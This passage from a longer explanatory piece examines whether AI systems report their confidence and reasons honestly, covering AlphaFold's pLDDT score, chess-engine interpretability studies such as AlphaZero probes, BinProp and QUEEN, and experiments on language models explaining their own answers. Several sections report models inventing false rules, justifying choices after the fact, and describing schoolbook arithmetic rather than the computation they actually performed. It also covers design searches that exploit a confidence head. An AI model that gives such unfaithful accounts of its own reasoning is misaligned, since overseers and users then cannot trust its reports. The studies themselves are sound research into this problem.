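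Crystal structures aren't perfect either, so as a baseline the team compared pairs of structures that contained the same molecules in differently packed crystals. The paired structures differed by a median of roughly 0.3 ångström, with some 5 percent of atoms more than 2 ångström apart. The most confident parts of AlphaFold's predictions had about twice the error of a repeated experiment. In Berkeley Lab's *When is AI alone adequate for answering scientific questions?*, Terwilliger says that the worst 10 percent can't be used for detailed work such as drug discovery.

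pLDDT was not necessarily wrong by the same amount. A residue can have an lDDT of 90 even if 40 percent of its distances are off by between 0.5 and 1 ångström, because the other 60 percent are within the strictest tolerance and all of them are within the other three. Some of the discrepancies also came from distorted structures or misplaced domains, which barely affect a local measure. But others were local errors in the backbone or side chains, which should be rare where the score is above 90. The sample shows both that people read too much into the score and that the score is sometimes wrong, and the published medians don't separate the two.

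### One sequence, several shapes

AlphaFold at first seems to fail on disordered proteins. About a third of the residues in human proteins are probably in disordered regions. Most of these residues get low scores, as they should, but about 14 percent, or roughly half a million, get a pLDDT of 70 or more. In regions where experiments have confirmed the disorder, the share is nearly 30 percent.

Many of these regions fold only in certain conditions, such as when they attach to another molecule. EMBL-EBI gives the example of 4E-BP2, a protein that helps control the production of other proteins. AlphaFold confidently predicts a helix in it, but the helix exists only while 4E-BP2 is bound to its partner. Measurements of the free protein show no stable structure. The bound form was in AlphaFold's training data.

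The high score for 4E-BP2 is correct as an estimate of how well the prediction will match the structure in the database. The confidence head was trained to estimate that match, using database structures as the reference. In this respect pLDDT resembles the output of an evaluation simulator, a system that gives whatever answer its evaluator would mark as true. This does no harm as long as the user wants to know what the evaluator measured. A biologist who asks what the free protein looks like in a cell wants to know something else, and pLDDT cannot show that it measures a different thing.

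The same applies to proteins that switch between two stable folds. AlphaFold might match one fold perfectly and deserve a score near 100, but the score would not indicate that the other fold exists. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues found a milder example when they checked pTM on long proteins. The prediction that seemed most overconfident turned out to be a plausible alternative shape of the protein, so whether it counts as an error depends on which shape the experiment captured.

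AlphaFold 2 also leaves out ligands, the small molecules that attach to a protein and often change its shape or function. This matters for drug design because most drugs are ligands. AlphaFold 3 can predict ligands together with the protein, and it scores all atoms rather than only the Cα.

This broadens what the score measures, but the score still depends on familiar examples. Suppose somebody replaces the amino acids that hold a ligand in its pocket with others that can't. A model that has learned the physics should move the ligand or lower its confidence, but one that has instead learned where this ligand usually sits in this family of proteins could put it back in the altered pocket with the same high score. Training on real complexes does little to discourage that, because the database contains few examples of a ligand failing to bind.

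### What a low score leaves open

A high pLDDT comes with a definite claim about a structure. According to EMBL-EBI, a low one can mean either that the region has no fixed shape or that it has one AlphaFold lacks the information to predict. Readers can't tell from the score alone whether it reflects a property of the protein or a limitation of AlphaFold.

*Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* (2025), from researchers at Duke University, shows that people can partly separate the two by looking at the structure itself. Some low-scoring regions are wide loops that touch nothing and break the ordinary rules of protein geometry. The coordinates of these regions, which the researchers call "barbed wire", have no predictive value. Other low-scoring regions are compact and look like normal protein, and a few are nearly correct. For example, parts of the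 human protein complex eukaryotic translation initiation factor 3 match the experimental structures very well despite low or very low scores.

It is hard to estimate how often this happens. The researchers found 551 predictions with a long, normal-looking stretch at low confidence, but only 35 had an experimental structure that covered a significant part of the doubtful region. Proteins that are hard for AlphaFold to predict also tend to be hard to study in the laboratory. Still, the packing and geometry in AlphaFold's own output gave the researchers information about its reliability that pLDDT had not.

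### Does AlphaFold report everything it could?

One test of honesty for the game engines was whether they displayed the same number they used to choose moves. AlphaFold's developers use pLDDT similarly. For each human protein, they ran five versions of the model and ranked the resulting structures by average pLDDT. Users therefore see the same score that helped select their structure, rather than a more flattering one added for display.

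Honesty in the stricter sense requires the report to match what the system takes to be most probable, which is harder to test. Verburgt and colleagues provide some relevant evidence. They ran the part of AlphaFold that builds the structure five times, randomly switching off half of its connections each time, and measured how much each residue moved between runs. Residues that moved more tended to have less accurate predictions, so the movement carries information about AlphaFold's errors.

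They then built EQAFold, a replacement for the pLDDT head that uses this movement and other inputs, including the activations of a separate language model trained on protein sequences. EQAFold gave high scores to 7.6 percent of the badly wrong residues, compared with 14 percent for AlphaFold. So a better report was possible with almost the same underlying predictions.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from information AlphaFold already had. Without the movement data, EQAFold's average error per residue rose from 4.80 to 5.04 points, and without the language model it rose to 5.13. But a version without any of the extra inputs had an error of 4.98, lower than either. If each input contributed independently, removing all of them should have raised the error the most. The differences are small, and a better network for the head or more careful selection of training examples may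 explain much of the gain.

pLDDT is most reasonably described as an honest but incomplete score. AlphaFold's training doesn't reward it for overstating its accuracy, and on average it doesn't. For a protein like those in the database, the score is an informative estimate, but only of how well the distances around a residue will match a measured structure. It comes without reasons, so a biologist can't tell whether a high score rests on thousands of related sequences or on one memorised structure. Nor can the biologist ask a different question, such as what would happen if the protein lost its partner, as they could with a colleague.

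### Searching for sequences that score well

So far, this section has considered the score for proteins that evolution produced. Protein designers instead want a new sequence that folds into a useful shape, and they can use a structure predictor's confidence score to search for one. A simple method starts with a random sequence, changes one amino acid at a time, runs the predictor again and keeps the change if the score rises. After thousands of steps, this produces a sequence with a very high confidence score.

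Calibration on natural proteins doesn't guarantee that this confidence is justified. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 percent of the sequences that fold as predicted score above 90, as do 1 percent of those that don't. If 80 percent of natural proteins fold as predicted, then more than 99 percent of the high-scoring ones do. But if only one in 10,000 candidate sequences folds as predicted, then for every 10,000 candidates, about 100 failures and an average of 0.8 successes will score above 90. Fewer than 1 percent of the high-scoring candidates fold as predicted, even though the predictor's error rates are the same in both cases.

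The problem is worse than this calculation suggests when designs come from a search, because a search doesn't draw candidates at random. Each step favours changes that raise the score, which may make the fold more stable or may exploit a mistake in the confidence head. The adversary that beat KataGo found its ring of stones in a similar way. A designer doesn't intend to fool AlphaFold, but the search can still do so because it selects for the score alone.

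Using the confidence score to choose among natural sequences is much safer than altering sequences to raise it. During training, AlphaFold's developers ran an early version on about 350,000 sequences without known structures, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on these along with the measured structures. Jumper and colleagues report that this considerably improved accuracy. The score was good enough for picking useful examples because nobody had altered the sequences to raise it.

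Running AlphaFold at every step is slow, so some researchers have trained faster models to imitate its scores. *AlphaFold Distillation for Protein Design* (2022) describes one, AFDistill. Its largest set of residue scores pairs 905,850 proteins with AlphaFold's own pLDDT values. A smaller set pairs 42,605 proteins with true lDDT values, calculated from measured structures. A model trained on the larger set learns to predict AlphaFold's estimate of its own accuracy, so it reproduces AlphaFold's overconfidence and adds errors of its own. Training against laboratory structures made pLDDT trustworthy, but the faster model learns from those structures only indirectly, through pLDDT.

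Designers often want a protein that binds to a particular target, such as a molecule on the surface of a virus. AlphaFold's confidence scores don't measure how strongly it will bind. A low PAE between the two proteins means that AlphaFold's predicted error in their relative position is small. Binding strength depends on how much more stable the proteins are together than apart, and AlphaFold's training didn't compare pLDDT or PAE with measurements of it. AlphaFold could therefore predict the complex accurately even if the design binds too weakly to be useful. The scores can help a designer decide which sequences to make first, but only a binding experiment can show what share of them work.

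## Can the reasons behind a superhuman engine's moves be put into words?

In a 2026 interview, former world chess champion Viswanathan Anand said people can no longer argue with chess engines. They can still disagree with a move, but "we have lost the ability to explain why". *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, which quotes the remark, is one of several recent attempts to turn what an engine computes into prose.

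A faithful explanation gives the factors that led the engine to choose a move. An explanation can also give reasons that a strong player would accept and could use in other games, even if those reasons played no part in the engine's choice. Suppose an engine moves a knight to the centre because its search found that every other move loses a pawn. A commentator who praises the knight's new square may be right, and a student may learn from the comment, but it isn't a faithful explanation because the engine chose the move to avoid losing a pawn.

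### Human concepts in AlphaZero's network

People can put an engine's reasons into words only if its network contains something that words can describe. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that AlphaZero's network does, although it learned chess without seeing a human game. They took positions from 100,000 human games and used small programs to label each position with human concepts, such as whether the player to move is in check, has both bishops or can capture the opponent's queen. Some of the labels came from the handwritten scoring rules in Stockfish 8, an older chess engine. They then fitted linear probes that predicted the labels from AlphaZero's activations.

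A probe might find a concept in the board itself rather than in anything AlphaZero had learned. To check this, McGrath and colleagues fitted separate probes to the raw board, to every layer of the network and to versions of the network from different stages of training. For many concepts, the probes did badly on the raw board and the untrained network, but improved sharply after about 32,000 of the million training steps.

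McGrath and colleagues also approximated AlphaZero's value estimate from the pieces alone:

$$\hat v = \tanh(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{d} + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{d}$ lists how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens the player has than the opponent, and the weights $\mathbf{w}$ show how much each kind of piece adds to the estimate. After about 128,000 training steps, the weights were close to the piece values that beginners learn. Subtler concepts, such as king safety and piece mobility, became important later than material.

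The probes' mistakes suggest that the network also looks ahead. A probe trained to predict Stockfish 8's score rated White's position too highly in 12 of its largest errors, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange. Stockfish 8's scoring rules can ignore such captures because its search plays them out. AlphaZero's network seems to take some of them into account before any search.

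In these results, human concepts describe the network's earlier layers best, and the layers closest to the choice of move remain largely unexplained. For most concepts, the probes stopped improving about halfway through the 20 layers. When McGrath and colleagues split the later layers' activations into components without using human labels, they could not interpret most of them. Some human concepts, including Stockfish 8's score for threats, also became a worse fit as AlphaZero grew stronger.

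Sometimes there may be no chess reason for an engine's preference. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two main replies on the third move, and many experts consider them equally good. After one training run, AlphaZero's network gave one of these replies, the Berlin defence, a probability of 93 percent and the other 2 percent. After another run from different random starting weights, it gave them 6 and 89 percent. A commentator could argue persuasively for either reply, but the network's preference probably came from accidents early in its training. A faithful explanation would describe those accidents, which would not help anyone play the opening.

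### Teaching grandmasters without words

McGrath and colleagues looked for concepts that people already had, but Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ones that were new to people. They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves, because these were likely to involve ideas the network had learned late.

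For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it had rejected. They then looked for a direction $v$ in the network's activations along which the preferred line always scored at least as high:

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ stands for the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line, $z_t^{-}$ for those after $t$ moves of a rejected line, and $T$ for the length of the lines. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries, sets most of those entries to zero, so the concept involves few activations. If a plan is meant to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

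Many of the resulting vectors fit only a single position or represent something people already know. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether they could teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero, one that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from the activations in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games, which removed 27.1 percent of the rest. Out of every 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 passed both tests.

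Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of the concepts. They were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to the preprint's acknowledgements. Each attempted about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

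| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(Schut and colleagues give the last change as +6, which would fit a score of 7 out of 16.) The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25 to 47 percent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

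This is encouraging, but the study was very small, and no grandmaster practised on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control. The test on student networks did include this control. Networks trained on random positions improved much less than those trained on examples of the concept, so the concept itself made a difference. The grandmasters, however, may simply have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level already look for moves that are not obvious.

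One puzzle shows what the grandmasters were trying to learn. A grandmaster made the natural move of developing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn on h6, and only then retreats to e3. Although the detour looks like a waste of time, it weakens the position of Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. In one critical line, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, and the sacrifice works only because of this weakness. If the pawn were still on its original square, White would be losing.

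So the reason for this particular move can be put into words, but the concept is harder to describe. Another puzzle on the same concept ends with White advancing a pawn in front of its own king, and Schut and colleagues admit that it is not clear exactly what the two plans have in common. They gave the grandmasters no names or descriptions for the concepts. They argue that any description would have to use words that already stand for familiar ideas, and a really new concept might need a new word.

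Of the attempts discussed here, this one comes closest to the engine's own reasons, because the concepts come from AlphaZero's activations and the choices its search made. In the study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) also tested whether such vectors affect play. When they shifted AlphaZero's activations towards a concept, it solved more puzzles on that theme. This is better evidence than a probe can give, because the intervention changed the moves. But the test used themes that people had already labelled, so it is only indirect evidence that the new concepts influence AlphaZero's choices. What the grandmasters learned also remains in the form of examples.

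### Describing the engine's plan

People can understand the individual moves in an engine's search tree, but there are far too many to read. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* tests whether a language model can condense the tree. For each of 100 puzzles, the researchers built a tree that contained Stockfish's best move for the player at every turn and up to three strong replies for the opponent. A language model described the tree in prose, and a language model then used the description to play the puzzle.

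A description of only the most likely line could look better than it was, so the opponent tried up to three replies at each turn. Play continued from the reply that the player handled worst. The score is the player's chance of winning from the final position, calculated with the Lichess formula. The two players were OpenAI's o3 and the weaker gpt-oss-120b, and o3 wrote all the descriptions in this table:

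| What the player received | Score of o3 | Score of gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| Names of the chess concepts in the puzzle | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| Description written from the concept names | 0.648 | 0.475 |
| Description of the tree | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| Description of the tree, revised after criticism by o3 | 0.851 | 0.654 |
| The tree itself | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| Stockfish's own moves throughout | 0.877 | 0.877 |

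The unrevised description improved o3's score about 83 percent as much as the tree did. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* concludes that putting a strategy into words is helpful but usually loses information. The loss can be avoided, since o3 did as well with the revised description as with the tree, and gpt-oss-120b did slightly better with the revised description. But revision helped only when the model writing the description had enough chess knowledge. When gpt-oss-120b wrote and revised the descriptions, revision lowered o3's score from 0.795 to 0.678.

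Concept names alone did not help o3. Someone who reads that a puzzle contains a fork, an attack on two pieces at once, still has to find which piece can make it. The weaker player improved a lot when o3 turned the names into a description. The researchers read these descriptions and found that o3 had added concrete moves from its own knowledge of chess. Some of the most useful content in these apparent explanations of the concepts therefore came from o3 itself.

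People also benefited. Thirty university students played puzzles from a children's chess manual and averaged 0.437 without help, 0.513 with o3's descriptions and 0.531 with the manual's own solutions. The best possible score was 0.722. When the opponent stuck to the main line, students scored higher with o3's descriptions (0.604) than with the manual's solutions (0.573). Individual scores varied by far more than these differences, but the pattern suggests that o3 described the main line well and was less helpful about how to respond to other moves.

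These descriptions give some of the engine's reasons, because Stockfish chose its moves by searching lines like the ones in the tree, but they don't explain why it evaluated the position at the end of each line as it did. This matters little in a puzzle, where a line often ends with checkmate or the win of a piece, which is obviously good. But many strong moves lead only to a slightly better position, and the engine's preference for them depends mostly on the evaluation.

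### Ideas that survive in new positions

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* studies these quieter advantages. The researchers took 100 positions from master games, each with a best move that gives an advantage of about one pawn and another move that loses it. Stockfish played on from both moves, producing two groups of later positions. The researchers gave a language model four positions from each group and asked it to find a motif, an idea that holds in the positions after the best move but not in the others. The model wrote the motif as a short computer program that returns true or false, so the researchers could test it on positions the model had not seen.

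A motif can separate the two groups by accident. In one example, the best move is a pawn capture, and the motif "Black has a pawn on d6" is true after this move and false after the alternative. But this motif explains little about why one side stands better.

The researchers detect such accidents with "nearby negatives". They follow the good line for some moves and then have the stronger side play a move that loses the advantage. In the example, the pawn is still on d6 but the advantage is gone, so the motif wrongly returns true. A motif's score is the lowest of its accuracies on good positions, bad positions and nearby negatives, so high accuracy on the first two cannot make up for failure on the third.

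Language models did very badly when asked directly for motifs. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 3.1 percent. One of its motifs required only that White's queen be on d1 and Black's on a5, which was also true in every nearby negative.

The researchers' method, BinProp, makes the model look for general ideas before it explains any move. The model proposes 100 motifs one at a time, and a program tests each on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. For example, "The player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5 percent of the winning positions and 5.5 percent of the losing ones. BinProp keeps a motif if its rate is more than one percentage point higher in winning positions than in losing ones and it does not largely repeat a better motif. To explain a move, BinProp selects motifs that are useful in general and fit the positions that follow the move. With BinProp, Fable 5's score rose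 to 29.6 percent, and all seven other models improved too.

The score of 29.6 percent is hard to interpret by itself and means less than the comparison between methods. A program that tossed a coin for every position would average about 35 percent, because its errors would be spread over all three groups. A real motif tends to give the same answer for similar positions, so when it fails, it often fails on a whole group.

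Other tests give some support to the score. The researchers used sets of ten motifs to judge which of two continuations was better, and sets with higher scores matched Stockfish's choice more often. Fifteen titled players compared explanations from the two methods and preferred BinProp's in 59.9 percent of 232 choices. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 48.5 to 70.9 percent, so the players may have had no real preference.

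BinProp supplies good reasons for the engine's move, but the researchers state that their score does not measure whether the motifs match the engine's internal reasoning. The method uses only Stockfish's moves and evaluations, not its activations. They also tested an earlier method that starts from activations, using probes to detect 21 human concepts in Leela's network and giving the five most relevant to a language model, which writes a commentary. With Fable 5 as the writer, it scored 5.1 percent. In one position its commentary mentioned a knight in the centre, while BinProp's explanation combined material, king safety and attacking pressure. Information from inside the engine did not lead to more general reasons in this case, though 21 concepts can capture only a little of what the network computes.

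### What a text summary leaves out

A language model can also receive the activations without anyone first translating them into concepts. *Exploring Collaboration between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (S I, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two versions of the same language model that could consult Leela. Both received a text listing Leela's top moves with their probabilities and values. One version also received 32 vectors that a small trained network computed from Leela's activations and inserted among the words of its input. Otherwise, the two versions had the same training.

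S I and colleagues call the difference in performance "verbalization debt". The largest models they tested had these results:

| Task | Text only | Text and activations |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a human player's move (accuracy) | 45% | 53% |
| Estimating how hard a puzzle is (correlation) | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Ranking puzzles by how interesting people find them (correlation) | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Commentary on a game (score from a language model) | 0.40 | 0.75 |

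The debt was small for predicting moves, because a list of good moves is already close to the answer. It was much larger for commentary and for judging whether a puzzle was interesting. A bigger language model did not make up for the missing information. In ranking puzzles, the largest model scored 0.08 with text alone, while a model less than a third of its size scored 0.38 with activations. The improvement also depended on what the vectors contained. The commentary score was 0.29 when the vectors came from a simpler program that encoded only the board.

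Twelve skilled players compared the commentaries and preferred the version with activations in 72 percent of 180 judgments. They saw a bigger difference in strategic insight than in accuracy. S I and colleagues conclude that text can preserve what is happening on the board but loses the reasons a move is strong.

The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The text was a short list of moves and numbers, so the debt measures what this list left out, and a fuller text might have left out less. The version with activations also wrote its commentary in ordinary words, and players found more insight in it. The result is a good argument against reducing an engine to its top moves before asking for an explanation, but not against explaining its moves in language.

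The better commentary may also give the model's own reasons rather than Leela's. Training rewarded the model for commentary that the judge scored highly, and a good reason the model came up with itself could score as well as an accurate account of what Leela had computed.

### A language model that plays like a grandmaster

Bhaskar and colleagues built QUEEN, which connects Leela to a language model more closely. Leela's network has 15 layers, and each layer produces one vector for every square of the board. QUEEN adds cross-attention layers to a small language model. As the model processes each word, these added layers weigh the 64 vectors by relevance and add the weighted mixture to the model's own activations. Leela's early layers feed the language model's early layers, and its later layers feed later ones.

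They first trained the bridge on questions whose answers a program could check, and kept both networks fixed. Easy questions were about where a piece stands, and harder ones were about which pieces attack or defend a square after a given sequence of moves. On the hardest kind of question, the model was right 96 percent of the time. The system needed the bridge to play well. In an early version, replacing Leela with a written list of the pieces lowered the playing strength from 1782 rating points to 514.

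The model learned what an explanation should look like from about 8,600 examples by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It then improved in seven rounds of a loop much like AlphaZero's, but with text in place of numbers:

1. The model names three promising moves in a position and writes an explanation of the position after each move.
2. Another language model merges the three texts into one explanation of the original position. Its instructions forbid it to add anything new.
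3. Stockfish compares the line of play in the merged explanation with the line the model originally gave. If the new line is worse where the two first differ, the program discards the merged explanation.
4. The model trains on the explanations that remain.

QUEEN's rating rose to 2697, close to the grandmaster median of 2730 in fast games on Lichess, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071. Each system played only 32 games, so the ratings are approximate, but the difference between QUEEN and Sol is very large. QUEEN is still weaker than Leela, and Bhaskar and colleagues regard this gap as another form of verbalization debt.

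The explanations were not as good as the moves. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the explanations from 1 to 5. For conceptual coherence, which means using chess ideas correctly and not inventing any, QUEEN got 2.76, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 3.30 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself 3.61. A model may give its own writing higher grades, but that would not explain why Gemini also scored higher than QUEEN. For the choice of variations to discuss, QUEEN did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, with 3.51.

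The training loop explains this pattern. Stockfish checks the moves in each explanation, but nothing checks a claim that a bishop pins a knight. If the model invents a pin, the merged explanation can repeat it, and the next version of the model is then trained on the mistake. The imaginary engine had the same problem, because its developers rewarded only its moves. QUEEN's commentary does have to contain good moves, but training doesn't penalize wrong reasons for them.

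In another experiment, Bhaskar and colleagues replaced GPT-5.6 Sol's examples with explanations that a program assembled from templates and Stockfish's old handwritten scoring rules. After three rounds of the loop, this version was rated 2497, compared with 2346 for QUEEN at the same stage. Two systems can therefore learn to play at a similar level from very different explanations, and a high rating doesn't show that either one explains its moves correctly.

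Bhaskar and colleagues were concerned that QUEEN might predict which move Leela would choose and add an explanation afterwards. They examined 1,000 positions in which at least five moves were almost equally good. QUEEN does not just copy Leela's choices, since it chose a different move in 53.8 percent of these positions, and in 14.7 percent its choice was not among Leela's top five.

But this also means that QUEEN's explanations often can't report Leela's reasons, because when Leela prefers another move, it has no reasons for choosing QUEEN's. At best, QUEEN gives its own reasons, which draw on information from Leela. The disagreement doesn't show that QUEEN does even this, since it could choose its own move and justify it afterwards, as other language models can when they explain their answers.

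### When good reasons are enough

A chess player could reply that it doesn't matter whose reasons these are, because people read explanations to improve their play. A coach who explains one of Magnus Carlsen's moves doesn't know exactly what Carlsen was thinking, but the lesson still succeeds if the student wins more games. A complete record of the calculations in an engine's network would be perfectly faithful but would teach the student nothing. On this view, the right test of an explanation is whether a player does better with it, which is the test used in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*.

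For learning chess, this reply is convincing. Players can also test good reasons themselves. In the puzzle with the bishop, they can put Black's pawn back on its original square and run the engine again. If White's advantage disappears, the pawn mattered, and the engine's evaluation depends on it, whatever happens inside the network. A player who thinks a move is bad can likewise change the feature that supposedly justifies it and see whether the engine still recommends the move, which restores a little of what Anand said people had lost.

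The reply is less convincing when somebody reads an explanation to decide whether to trust the engine. In the games KataGo lost to the adversary, it left its ring of stones undefended. Suppose a language model had explained one of those moves by saying that it gained territory elsewhere on the board. The explanation might have been true, and in most games the territory would have been a good reason for the move, but here the explanation would have made a spectator more confident in a losing move. A faithful explanation would have included the assumption that the ring was safe, and an amateur who knew the trick could have objected to it.

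Methods that treat the engine's evaluation as the truth can't provide this kind of warning. BinProp looks for ideas that fit the positions Stockfish rates highly, so if Stockfish overrates a position, BinProp will look for reasons the position is good. Chess players can usually accept that risk, because a bad recommendation can lose them at most a game.

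## Can a language model explain its own answers?

Unlike a chess engine, a language model can give a fluent explanation of how it reached an answer, but the explanation may not describe what happened in the network. Language models learn to write explanations largely from ones that people wrote, and they may learn to produce the answers in some other way. QUEEN's commentary raised the same doubt, since QUEEN could pick a move first and justify it afterwards. To test such explanations, researchers need tasks where they know at least part of how the model gets its answers.

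### Learning a task without learning to explain it

In early 2026, Emil Ryd and co-authors built four tasks of this kind for the study *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*. The tasks were sorting numbers, solving chess puzzles, looking up colours in tables and playing an invented board game. They trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, to answer in a single forward pass, without writing out any steps. They then asked each model to justify its answers. For every task except chess, they also asked it, in a separate conversation, to state the rules. Another language model, given the correct rules, graded the replies.

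The lookup task contains a hidden step. Each example has one table that gives a number for each Greek letter and another that gives a colour for each number. To answer for a pair of letters, the model has to subtract the smaller number from the larger and look up the colour for the difference. If α is 9, β is 4 and the colour for 5 is green, the correct answer for α and β is green. The instructions don't include the subtraction, so the model has to learn it from examples. Memorising the tables doesn't help, because they change every time. A model that gets new tables right is almost certainly subtracting, and a faithful explanation would include that step.

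The board game, Hot Square Capture, is new, so the models can't have read about it. Each player has one piece on a four-by-four board. White starts at a1 and Black at d4, and a piece moves one square at a time, horizontally or vertically. A player wins by capturing the other piece, but can capture only from a "hot" square, whose column and row numbers add up to an even number. For example, a1 is hot (1 + 1 = 2) and a2 is not. The game has only 480 positions, so the researchers could work out the best move in each.

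Accuracy rose on all four tasks during training, but the explanations did not improve in chess or Hot Square Capture. Overall, the study found that the models made up incorrect reasons. One reply about Hot Square Capture gave the false rule that a move is valid if the square between the two pieces is hot.

Sorting was a partial exception. Both models could usually state that the numbers go in increasing order, though one reply described a kind of alphabetical order instead. But increasing order is also the most obvious guess, and when a model justified its answer, the sorted list was already in the conversation. A version of the lookup task with addition in place of subtraction showed how misleading a lucky guess can be. The trained models often stated the rule correctly, but they had guessed it about as often before training.

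Perhaps the models failed because training had never required them to reason in words. The researchers therefore trained both models on Hot Square Capture again, this time with reinforcement learning, and let them reason freely in writing before each move. Both learned the game, but neither learned to state the rules or give correct reasons for its moves. Llama began to state false rules, while gpt-oss-20b kept writing that it did not know the rules.

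The researchers were surprised, but the reward depended only on the move, as it did for the imaginary engine with a text generator. A sentence such as "I don't know the rules" didn't lower the model's reward as long as a good move followed. Reasoning in words improves accuracy only if the model uses that reasoning to reach its answer, and in such a small game it apparently didn't need to.

### How far the failures generalise

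One reader objected that two small models without training in reasoning provide little evidence about other language models. Ryd replied that gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, which addresses the point about reasoning but not the one about size, because both models are small.

The training was also very narrow. The models often did notably worse when the task changed slightly, for example when they had to insert a new number into a sorted list. They may have learned something closer to a reflex for one type of prompt than a rule they could use elsewhere, and the network may have contained no simple rule to report.

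Training also damaged the models' language. After long training on chess, they tended to answer any question about chess with a move. Without ordinary conversations in the training data, they completely lost the ability to explain moves. The chess result therefore doesn't show whether the models have no access to their reasons or can no longer talk about chess. This objection matters less for the other tasks, which needed much less training.

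Another commenter suggested why models might be able to report some learned habits but not these. Human writing includes many people who take risks and describe themselves as risk-takers, so a model that learns to choose risky bets can draw on that pattern when it describes itself. Human writing includes hardly anyone who sees a table of Greek letters and knows that the task is to subtract. If this is right, a model's self-descriptions will be most accurate for traits that people commonly have words for and least accurate for the unfamiliar skills that make superhuman systems valuable.

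### Can a reader recover the move from the explanation?

A second kind of test leaves the model unchanged. If an explanation identifies what favours a chess move, a reader should be able to work out the move from the text even when its name is removed. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) tested this on 200 endgame puzzles. GPT-4.1-mini chose a move in each puzzle and explained it in three styles: briefly, as a calculation and as a lesson. Parfenova masked the explicit references to moves, then gave the position and the masked text to a language model, the decoder, which had to name the move.

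When GPT-4.1-mini was also the decoder, it recovered the move it had originally chosen in 38 to 40 percent of cases, depending on the style, and named the puzzle's correct move in only 6 to 9 percent. GPT-4.1-mini had originally found the correct move in only about 8 percent of puzzles, so a faithful explanation would usually point to a wrong move. The low rate of correct moves therefore isn't evidence that the explanations were unfaithful.

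The first figure seems to show that the explanations contain much of the justification for the chosen move. But the decoder was the same model that had chosen the move, and it could see the board, so it might have picked the same move without reading the explanation. When Llama 3.3 70B or Qwen3 32B did the decoding, the recovery rate fell to between 6 and 10 percent.

Parfenova then gave these two decoders different combinations of board and text for 50 of the puzzles. They recovered GPT-4.1-mini's move at these rates:

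| What the decoder received | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Board only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Masked explanation only | 0% | 0% |
| Board and masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Board and an explanation from another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Board and unmasked explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

Adding the masked explanation to the board raised the rate of recovering the move by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Explanations with the moves left in made recovery easy, mainly because they give the answer away. Even the masked ones may have revealed a little, since 57 percent of a sample still mentioned promoting a pawn, which few legal moves do.

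These decoders were weak at chess and often gave no usable move, which counted as a failure. A strong player might have got more from the same text. The controls also don't show how often GPT-4.1-mini would have repeated its choice from the board alone, so the explanations could account for most of the 38 to 40 percent or almost none of it.

The explanations did influence a model that read them, even when they had nothing to do with the position. In another experiment, Qwen2.5-32B ranked all the legal moves in each position. It put the correct move among its top three in 42 percent of puzzles when it saw only the board, but in only 26 percent when it also saw a brief explanation from a different puzzle.

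Even a perfect score on this test would not show that the explanations are faithful, because a reader could also work out the move from a good argument that played no part in the choice.

### Adding one way and describing another

Researchers can check an explanation more directly if they can trace the computation behind the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the sum while a parallel path computed its last digit. A sum in the nineties that ends in 5 has to be 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the method taught in school of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

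Like a chess coach's explanation, the model's explanation of its arithmetic would help a learner, but it doesn't describe how the model got its answer. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance. Getting better at arithmetic would not by itself correct the explanation, because the model learned to explain from a different part of its training.

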